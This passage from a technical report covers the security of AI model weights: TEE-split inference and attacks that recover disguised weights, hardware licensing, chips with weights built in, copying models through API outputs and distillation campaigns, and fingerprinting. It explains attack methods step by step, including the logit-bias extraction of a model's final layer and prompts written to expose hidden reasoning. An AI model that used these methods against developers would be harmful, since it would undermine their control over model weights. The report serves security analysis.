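Here C<sub>a</sub> is the encrypted block at memory address a, M<sub>a</sub> is the plaintext, and ⊕ is XOR. K is a stream of random-looking bits that AES generates from the model key k, a number n chosen for the model, and the address a.

The circuit can calculate K while it waits for the encrypted block to arrive, so decryption adds little delay. Including the address gives every block a different K. If two blocks had the same K, an attacker could cancel it by XORing the encrypted blocks, and wherever one block contained zeros, the result would reveal the other block's weights.

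However, the developer encrypts the weights file before knowing where each phone will put it in memory, so the phone would have to load the weights at agreed addresses or re-encrypt them in a protected part of the chip.

*Tessera* considers four attacks by an owner who controls the operating system and can open the case:

| Attack | Intended defense |
|---|---|
| Freeze the memory chips or probe their wiring | Shared memory holds only encrypted weights and never the key |
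| Use another component to read the accelerator's internal memory | A hardware firewall admits only the accelerator |
| Interrupt the model and run a program that reads what it left behind | A circuit erases the weights and the key before the next program starts |
| Alter the approved app, or use its key package in another app | The chip checks the app's signature against the hash in the package |

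Nobody has built the chip, so the case for these defenses rests on its design alone. But the paper demonstrates the problem they address. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, an attacker with administrator rights recovered every byte of three small models from shared memory without exploiting a bug.

The paper also reports AES and memory delays measured on three existing machines. Generating K for 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while fetching data from memory took 39 to 72. From these figures, the paper projects that Tessera could reach about 98% of normal memory speed, though the projection leaves out some of the delays in real memory systems.

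Tessera does not yet detect changes to the encrypted weights. If the phone's owner flips a bit in an encrypted block, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight. According to *Tessera*, this could make a model misclassify its inputs. An attacker might also learn about the weights by comparing the model's answers before and after each change. The threat model excludes attacks that cut into the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its power use. If one of these revealed a single phone's private key, the attacker could unwrap the model key and publish the decrypted weights.

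### Why designers split a model in two

Existing phones and laptops do not have Tessera's circuit, and their TEEs are often too small for a language model. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 GB, half the memory of an 8 GB phone. As *TZ-LLM* describes, permanently keeping the weights in protected memory makes answers faster but prevents other apps from using that memory.

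Speed is another obstacle, because a TEE on these devices usually covers the main processor but not the GPU. Running a whole model in such a TEE can slow it by up to 50 times, according to Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*. GPUs with their own protection are mostly recent NVIDIA server models, according to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) says that running an entire leading language model inside a TEE is impractical, and that the mainstream approach is to protect only part of the model.

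The device keeps a small secret part of the model inside the TEE and runs most of the computation on the GPU. Some designs leave the GPU's weights in plaintext, while others disguise them. In both cases, the device's owner can study everything outside the TEE, so the protection depends on how much the weights on the GPU reveal.

### What the exposed weights reveal

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of splitting a model. Their attacker starts with a public model of the same type, copies in the exposed weights and fills the gaps by training on the protected model's answers. The attacker can request fewer than one answer for every 100 examples in the original training data.

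The main tests paired each of three small image classifiers with each of four datasets. The table shows the stolen copy's accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and its average accuracy across all 12 pairings relative to that of an attacker who sees no private weights.

| Scheme | What stays inside the TEE | Copy's accuracy | Average, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00× |
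| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the activation functions | 74.8% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest multiplied by a secret number | 79.3% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | The activation functions, with the other layers disguised | 78.5% | 4.28× |
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28× |

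On average, ShadowNet gave no more protection than leaving the whole model exposed. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of its disguised weights.

Putting more of the model inside the TEE helped, but the amount needed varied unpredictably between models and datasets. For the four schemes with an adjustable protected portion, the TEE had to do between 82% and 95% of the arithmetic on average to match full protection, which removes most of the benefit of using the GPU.

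Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which developers work. Developers usually train all of a public model on private data and then decide which part to hide. By then, the training has changed weights throughout the model.

Their repair, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional layers, called slices, on the private data. The slices stay in the TEE, while the GPU runs most of the public model. The TEE also has to hide the numbers that pass between the slices and the GPU. It adds a random mask r to its data h, and the GPU applies a public layer g to the sum. Because g is linear, the TEE can remove the effect of the mask:

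g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

TEESlice reduced the copy's accuracy on the ResNet-18 test to 10.9%, and its average accuracy to 1.23 times the level under full protection. The TEE did only about 5% of the arithmetic, but the ResNet-18 version still ran four to six times slower than an unprotected one on the researchers' PC.

TEESlice protects what a developer adds to a public model. A company that trained its whole model privately has no public part to leave outside the secure hardware, so it would need a different method.

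### Disguised weights and their direction

Undoing the disguise on a model's weights must take the TEE less computation than doing the original arithmetic, so most schemes shuffle the columns of each weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) showed why this fails for models fine-tuned from public ones.

A column of weights is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Multiplying the column by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction, and shuffling the columns changes only their places in the matrix. Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its public original and 0.80 from the next-closest column.

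The attack, ArrowMatch, undoes the shuffling by pairing each disguised column with the public column closest in direction. It then estimates the columns' original lengths from the public model and corrects the estimates with a little more training. It paired columns correctly more than 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attacked five schemes on BERT, a vision model and two versions of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion weights. In one test, the larger GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker who saw none of the private weights reached 67% accuracy. With the disguised weights, the same attacker reached about 95% against every scheme, as high as with no protection.

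To hide the directions, they proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a different amount of the same secret arrow v to each column w<sub>i</sub> before shuffling:

w̄<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>v

The TEE stores v and the secret numbers p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub>, so it can correct the GPU's output with little computation. The largest GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds when it ran entirely in the TEE. ArrowMatch's accuracy on the film reviews fell to 60%.

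In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak. Every column contains some of the same v, so an attacker with the whole disguised matrix can estimate its direction. Let P be the operation that removes everything pointing in that direction, so that Pv = 0. Then:

Pw̄<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>Pw<sub>i</sub>

With the secret addition gone, the attacker can apply P to the public columns too and compare directions again. The attack needs the disguised weights and the public model, but no outputs from the protected model. In six tests, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

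Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers trust to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that this requires showing that anyone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, whereas Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like that problem.

Using more secret arrows weakens the new attack but requires more arithmetic from the TEE. With 512 arrows, the attacker still matched 99.98% of BERT's columns, but the copied model agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a two-way choice. Undoing r arrows takes roughly 2r/n times as much arithmetic as running an ordinary layer with n inputs and n outputs. For BERT, where n = 768, undoing 512 arrows would take the TEE about a third more arithmetic than running the layer itself.

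Researchers keep proposing repairs. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports a disguise that makes inference take 1.49 times as long, compared with 112 times as long for running the model in a TEE. LoRO also builds its masks from a small number of directions, so it needs testing against attacks like Liu and colleagues'. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) develops a general attack on this family of disguises and suggests two new design elements to resist it. ArrowCloak lasted about a year, so developers should be slow to trust a new disguise that only its inventors have attacked.

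The attacks in *Game of Arrows* and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* only work if the attacker has a public model for comparison. A company that publishes a model and then sells a fine-tuned version is therefore exposed to them. A company is safer if its base model has never been released or leaked.

Another option is to bring the accelerator into the TEE, as *ASGARD* does for existing Arm chips. *ASGARD* claims almost no loss of speed. This approach keeps the weights off an untrusted accelerator, but the model still has to fit in the available memory.

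### Weights built into the circuits

The chip start-up Taalas has built a language model's weights into the circuits of a chip. The chip, called the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Willison (2026) gives its speed as 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* says this clearly reduces the model's quality.

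Taalas built the chip for speed, and Llama's weights were already public. If a developer built a secret model into a chip the same way, customers would receive no file to copy. A thief would have to read the weights from the circuits, perhaps by opening the chip and photographing its layers, or train another model to imitate its answers.

The developer could withhold such a chip or replace it with a newer one, but could not rewrite the weights in its circuits. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for small fine-tuned additions, so its behavior is not completely fixed. Recalling the model would mean getting the chips back. Otherwise, a chip with no license check would keep working as long as it had power.

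Size is another limit, since a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips at 8 billion weights per chip. Willison also expects a long lead time for putting each new model into silicon, so a developer that improves its models every few months might receive chips that are already out of date.

### Chips that refuse unlicensed models

Every protection described so far fails once the decrypted weights leak. A leaked copy would be much harder to use if machines ran only licensed weights.

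*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips called FlexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small supervisor processor. The supervisor monitors every instruction and data transfer, and could enforce both licenses and limits on training. The paper describes the hardware as conceptual and treats offline licensing as a separate mechanism worth pursuing alongside it.

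A license could apply to the model or to the chip. With a model license, the supervisor might calculate a hash of the weights as they load and check for a valid signature on that hash. The supervisor would need a list of approved models rather than banned ones, because a tiny change to the weights would be enough to evade a ban. Anyone who fine-tuned a model would then need a new approval. The supervisor would also have to recognize when a program was running a model, even if the owner disguised the calculation.

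A processor with an expiring license stops doing some or all of its work unless the owner renews the license. The license doesn't distinguish between legal and leaked models, so an owner could run stolen weights until it expired. The licensing authority could then refuse to renew it if it had learned of the stolen weights.

Either kind of license would stop leaked weights only under demanding conditions:

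- **Nearly all suitable chips have the check.** Otherwise, users of leaked models can buy other chips or rent them abroad.
- **Older chips are no longer available.** Existing GPUs have no such supervisor and may work for years. Small models are even harder to control, since heise online notes that Llama 3.1 8B runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, though very slowly.
- **Owners cannot defeat the hardware.** The supervisor faces the same kind of owner who can defeat server TEEs with an interposer.
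- **People trust whoever signs the licenses.** The signer could favor some companies, cut off a country or make a mistake that stops thousands of machines.

The first two conditions are easier to meet for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) aimed for deployment by 2027, in time for major data center construction. Each data center built without the supervisors adds to the supply of unrestricted chips.

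### The case against an off switch

NVIDIA rejects such controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that they would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company notes that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for officials. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

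David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote the post in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* adds that US policymakers were considering hardware that could track or disable chips. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object to such hardware, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that another government can switch off.

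NVIDIA's argument is partly about secret controls that work without the user's consent. FlexHEG's designers also want chips that people can trust to have no backdoors. A published license check would not be secret, and an expiring license needs no remote channel that a hacker could take over.

The signer is still a single point of failure. Someone who stole the signing key could approve any model, and someone who disabled the signer could make every license lapse. The designers could require several independent organizations to sign each license, so that stealing one key would not be enough, but a dispute among them could then block renewals for everyone. A country that feared losing its licenses would have good reason to make or buy chips without the check, and leaked models would run on those.

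## Copying a sealed model through its outputs

A customer can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights, by collecting enough of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Even hardware that protected the weights perfectly would not prevent this, because the customer is paying to receive the answers.

### Exact weights, some weights or similar behavior

People use the term "model stealing" for attacks with very different results.

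Researchers have recovered all of a model's weights from its answers only for small, simple networks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why these methods do not scale to language models. Many of them change the input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, so an attacker cannot make such small changes. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.

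Researchers have recovered parts of language models. Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer, and *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other recovered parts, such as the decoding algorithm, which picks each token from the model's probabilities. An attacker cannot answer prompts with these parts alone.

In distillation, the imitator trains a different model, the student, on answers from the original, the teacher. This doesn't recover the teacher's weights, and the student's weights and architecture can be quite unlike the teacher's, but the student may acquire many of the same skills. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy (performing as well as the original on some set of tasks) from fidelity (giving nearly the same output for every input). An imitator who wants a useful product needs only accuracy.

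### One layer for a few dollars

Carlini and colleagues attacked the last layer of the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For a prompt p, the scores are:

z = W g(p)

Here g(p) is a list of h numbers from the earlier layers, and W is a matrix with h columns and one row for each of the l tokens. The vocabulary is much larger than h, and this makes the attack possible:

1. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and collects all l scores for each.
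2. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W. After about h lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can read off h, the width of the model.
3. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then gives WG, where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. The attacker has the layer, apart from this scrambling.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let users add a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens. The attackers used the bias to push a token i into the top five and compared its log-probability y<sub>i</sub> with that of the usual top token, y<sub>R</sub>:

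z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>R</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>R</sub> − B

Repeating this for four tokens at a time revealed the whole list of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width (h) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

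OpenAI permitted the attack and confirmed the widths. The researchers did not extract the layer from the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure.

One layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights (4,096 × 32,000) in LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the next layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack. The developer of a sealed model can leave the bias setting and the log-probabilities out of the approved software from the start. But the machine's owner can also look for clues outside the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

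### Training the student

To distill a model, the imitator gathers prompts x<sub>i</sub> that cover the skills it wants, saves the teacher's answers y<sub>i</sub>, and trains the student to make those answers more probable. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce:

−Σ<sub>i</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

A company can distill its own model better than an outsider can. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says authorized distillers can also train on the teacher's internal probabilities and activations. The probabilities show how likely every alternative token was, while a saved answer shows only the tokens in the output. Sealing a model therefore means an imitator learns less from each answer.

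Imitators can make up some of the difference by collecting the reasoning steps the teacher writes before its final answer. The Frontier Model Forum says the student's ability also depends on how many answers the imitator obtains and how much computing power the imitator has.

A student model can improve beyond the answers it copies. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes how a model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the hard problems in its next stage of training, which rewards correct solutions. It then learns from those solutions too.

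### The accusations of 2026

American developers say that Chinese competitors have distilled their hosted models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its models, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

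In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made larger claims:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained its Qwen models on the results |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges |
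| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded requests from users of certain coding tools and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce training data |

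These counts do not equal the number of training examples, because some exchanges served other purposes, such as cleaning data or answering a customer.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that month. According to Caixin Global (2026), the advisory accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024.

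OpenAI followed on September 30 by accusing Moonshot of distilling its models, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* says that on July 24 and 25 OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one technique for exposing hidden reasoning, and that it later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used the material for its Kimi K3 model. But Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so only material from the campaign's first two weeks could have contributed to it.

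Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims when Liu wrote in February. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported an earlier accusation in June. That article, in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has also denied similar American accusations, according to TechRadar.

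Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers outside the accused companies pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

No independent party has published the server logs or training data that would confirm or refute the accusations, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry. The counts are better evidence of how much an imitator might try to collect than of how much any student model gained.

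### What a host can see

Anthropic could make these accusations only because the requests passed through its servers. According to Tom's Hardware, the suspicious traffic was unusually heavy, repetitive and focused on a few skills. Anthropic's defenses include identity checks, bans, software that detects extraction attempts, and summaries shown in place of Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic claims, according to IBTimes UK, that early evidence showed distillers harvested 90% to 99% less data.

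The developer of a sealed model that runs offline has few of these defenses.

| | Hosted service | Sealed copy offline |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection | Visible as unusual traffic, unless the imitator disguises it | Hidden from the developer |
| Response to abuse | The host can block requests and close accounts immediately | The developer can refuse the next lease, if it finds out |
| New defenses | Apply to every user at once | Require an update on the customer's machine |
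| Volume | Can grow with every new fake account | Limited by the customer's hardware and any cap in the sealed software |

An offline copy would also let an imitator test ways of exposing the model's reasoning without the developer noticing. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for exposing Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

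The sealed copy does have an advantage in the last row of the table, because a customer with one server can query the model only as fast as that server runs. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day because it could draw on Anthropic's data centers.

### A speed limit inside the sealed software

The developer can lower this ceiling by building a limit into the approved program. The customer could remove a limit placed anywhere else, but changing this one would alter the program's measurement.

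Suppose the program produces at most r tokens a second. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the customer can collect at most:

tokens per month = 2,592,000 × r

A model generating 100 tokens a second produces about 259 million tokens a month. The advisory's "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange, which would give 259,000 exchanges a month. The next table uses the same ratio to estimate how long a customer would need to match each of four collections that Anthropic alleges.

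| Size of collection | At 10 tokens a second | At 100 tokens a second | At 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 exchanges (DeepSeek, February report) | 174 days | 17 days | 1.7 days |
| 400,000 exchanges (Xiaomi) | 1.3 years | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 3.4 million exchanges (Zhipu) | 11 years | 1.1 years | 39 days |
| 151 million exchanges (Alibaba) | 480 years | 48 years | 4.8 years |

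Long reasoning or coding tasks can use far more than 1,000 tokens each, which would lengthen these times. But Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so an imitator may not need as many.

A limit strict enough to prevent distillation would also interfere with ordinary work. If 1,000 hospital employees each requested 20 answers a day, at 500 tokens per answer, the model would have to produce 10 million tokens a day, an average of 116 a second. That exceeds the limit of 100 tokens a second, and demand would be much higher during working hours. A daily allowance would handle busy periods better, but the hospital could still collect 600,000 exchanges in a month by saving its normal traffic. Most would be about medicine, so a student trained on them would probably imitate the model's medical skills best.

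The limit needs a clock and, like any metered license, protected counters. A customer could speed up the clock to get more answers per day, but the lease would then run out sooner if it uses the same clock. As long as nobody can turn that clock back, a 30-day lease at 100 tokens a second allows 259 million tokens in total, however fast the clock runs. A customer with ten licensed machines would get ten times as many unless the license server divided one allowance among them.

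When the customer renews the lease, the program could report only the number of tokens used. The developer could then ask about a sudden increase without seeing any patient data, but could not tell an imitator from a busy hospital by the total alone.

### What survives revocation

Distillation usually loses some of the teacher's ability. The student learns only from answers to the imitator's prompts, so it can match the teacher on common tasks and fail on unusual ones. The size of the loss is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum says distillation can transfer abilities to a smaller model with "minimal performance loss". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a more cautious claim by the White House adviser Michael Kratsios that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones. A model can appear to match another on popular tests and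 still be worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues' theorem implies that a customer who collected enough answers could keep reducing the difference, but it does not specify how many a real student would need.

A student trained without authorization will probably also lack the teacher's safeguards, which Anthropic says do not transfer. Anthropic also says a student can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, a filter in the sealed software that blocks dangerous answers would not fully prevent a student from acquiring dangerous abilities.

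When the developer revokes the sealed model, the student keeps running, because it needs no key or lease. But revocation stops the customer from collecting more answers, which matters if the student is still weak or the developer is about to release a better model. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer protecting its sales can still gain a lot by cutting off an imitator that needs continued access to keep up.

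A developer that revokes a model because it is dangerous has less to gain, because a student model trained on the original's outputs may be worse at most tasks and still be good enough at the one that prompted the revocation.

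## What partial protection is worth: delay, cost and tracing

Every practical lock on model weights fails against some recipients. A developer may still want one, because it can deter some people, slow others down and help identify whoever leaks a copy.

### Whom a breakable lock affects

| What the lock can still do | Who feels it | Who hardly notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stop casual copying | Careless holders, and customers who would share a file if it were easy | Anyone with a tool that removes the lock |
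| Delay the first leak | Everyone waiting for an unlocked copy | Someone who already has one |
| Raise the skill and money needed | Individuals and small companies | States |
| Withhold updates and support | Businesses that need a current, reliable model | Someone who needs the model for one task |
| Make a leaker identifiable | Customers with a contract, a deposit or a reputation to lose | Private users, and thieves who steal someone else's copy |

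Raising the cost of an attack works best against people who weigh it against the price of a license. Attacks on server hardware use cheap equipment but take considerable skill, so a small company may find a license cheaper. But a company that plans to resell the model can spread the cost of an attack over thousands of customers. If anyone posts an unlocked copy, later users can run it without the skill or money an attack requires.

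An unlocked copy also stays at the version that leaked. A business that relies on it gets no bug fixes and no support when it fails, and within a few months it may be using a worse model than its competitors. Some of these businesses will decide to pay the developer for access instead.

### What delay was worth to game publishers

PC games provide good evidence on the value of a temporary lock. Many sellers protect new games with Denuvo, software meant to stop unlicensed copies from running. Hacking groups try to remove it, and the time they need varies by game.

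William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used this variation in a study published online in 2024. He examined 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to heise online's *Games*, he compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that were still uncracked. He had no sales records, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

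A game that hackers cracked in its release week earned about 20% less total revenue than it would have if its Denuvo protection had held. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at 5% for a crack after six weeks, and almost nothing after 12. For a game that would otherwise have earned $10 million, protection that lasted six weeks instead of failing in the release week would have saved about $1.5 million. Another six weeks would have saved only about $500,000 more.

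The comparison would be misleading if hackers cracked the most popular games first. Volckmann checked for this and found that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly a game was cracked, though other differences could still have affected the result. Denuvo protected an average of 15% of total revenue, with a median of 20%, according to the study as quoted in HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*.

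Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that removing it after 12 weeks cost publishers nothing on average and that players dislike its technical side effects.

A locked model might follow the same pattern if customers pay mainly for the newest version and a better one arrives within months. The comparison is weaker for a hospital that signs a five-year contract, because most of the revenue would come long after the first three months. Businesses may also be less willing than gamers to use pirated software, which would reduce the cost of an early leak to the developer.

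### Catching a dishonest host with secret prompts

A developer can also try to catch people who misuse a copy instead of stopping them. Cheng and colleagues, who defined the ideal OML lock that needs permission for every prompt, also designed a weaker version called OML 1.0. It is meant for companies that host a model and sell access to it:

1. The developer trains secret pairs of prompts and responses into the model. These pairs are its fingerprints. In the experiments, each prompt was the opening of an ordinary paragraph and each response was a random English word.
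2. A company that wants to host the model signs a license and puts down a deposit.
3. For each prompt from a customer, the host asks a central platform for a signed permission. The platform uses these requests to work out what the host owes.
4. Testers posing as ordinary customers send the secret prompts to the host's public service.
5. If a secret response comes back and the host has no permission for that prompt, the platform takes money from the deposit.

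The model doesn't check for permission, so a dishonest host gets full-quality answers until a tester catches it. In exchange, the model runs at its normal speed on ordinary hardware.

Suppose the host skips the permission for a share α of all prompts, chosen at random, and testers send n secret prompts. The host gets away with each one with probability 1 − α, so the probability of catching it at least once is:

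1 − (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>

If the host cheats on 5% of prompts and testers send 100, the testers catch it with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%.

| Share of prompts without permission (α) | 20 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The deposit also has to be large enough that cheating loses money on average. If a host keeps whatever it saved by cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed those savings. A deposit slightly larger than the savings is enough when the chance of being caught is 99.4%, but at 10% it would have to be more than ten times the savings.

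Each secret prompt works only once, because an accusation reveals it to the host, which can then block it. At ten tests a day, 1,000 prompts would last 100 days.

Testers could also be dishonest, either warning the host or inventing a response to frame it. Cheng and colleagues would give each tester a different set of prompts and keep the correct responses secret, so a tester could not fake a match without guessing the correct word. The system then needs at least one honest tester with enough prompts.

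### How many fingerprints a model can hold

Fingerprinting a model by training it to give strange answers can make its ordinary answers worse. Cheng and colleagues found that they could add about 1,000 fingerprints to Mistral-7B and keep its accuracy close to the original model's, provided that they repeatedly blended the new weights with the original ones during training.

Hosts often train a model further, which can accidentally erase its fingerprints. To measure this, the researchers fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on 50,000 general instructions.

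| Fingerprints added | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Adding 8,192 fingerprints instead of 1,024 increased the number left working by only 64%. If a share s of fingerprints survives, each test succeeds with probability αs instead of α. For the host that cheats on 5% of prompts (α = 0.05), 100 tests would catch it 97% of the time if 70% of the fingerprints survive, and 91% of the time if 47% survive.

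A host may also add its own instructions to each customer's prompt, such as a request to answer cheerfully. In tests with ten such instructions, only 47% of the fingerprints worked in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Including similar wording when adding the fingerprints raised this to 98%.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality. Each fingerprint paired a secret prompt with an unusual but sensible response. To choose the response, they excluded the most likely next tokens, which together covered 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three. Learning such a response changes the model less than learning a random word. When they added 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

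A sensible response is also easier for an unrelated model to give by chance. With three candidates, the chance could be as high as one in three, so a single match proves little. Let M be the number of prompts tested, m the number of matches the developer requires before accusing anyone, and k the number of candidate responses. The probability of a false accusation is then at most:

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)<sup>2</sup>)

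With 100 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

### A different mark in each copy

Fingerprints that are the same in every copy can show that a suspicious service runs the developer's model, but not which customer leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that identifying the customer requires a different mark in each copy.

This makes distribution more expensive. Copies with different fingerprints have different weights, so each customer has to download a separate encrypted file instead of a shared one. The developer also has to mark every copy. Cheng and colleagues needed about an hour on four modest GPUs to add 1,024 fingerprints to a 7-billion-parameter model. At an hour per copy, marking copies for 1,000 customers would take about six weeks on the same machine, and much longer for a larger model.

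A fingerprint identifies which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If a thief broke into a hospital and posted its model, the fingerprint would trace the leak to the hospital. A contract could still make the hospital pay, which would give careless holders a reason to guard their copies better.

### When recipients compare copies

Two or more customers can work together to hide where a leaked model came from. If no two copies share a fingerprint, the customers can run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the results differ, so that a secret prompt never produces its secret response.

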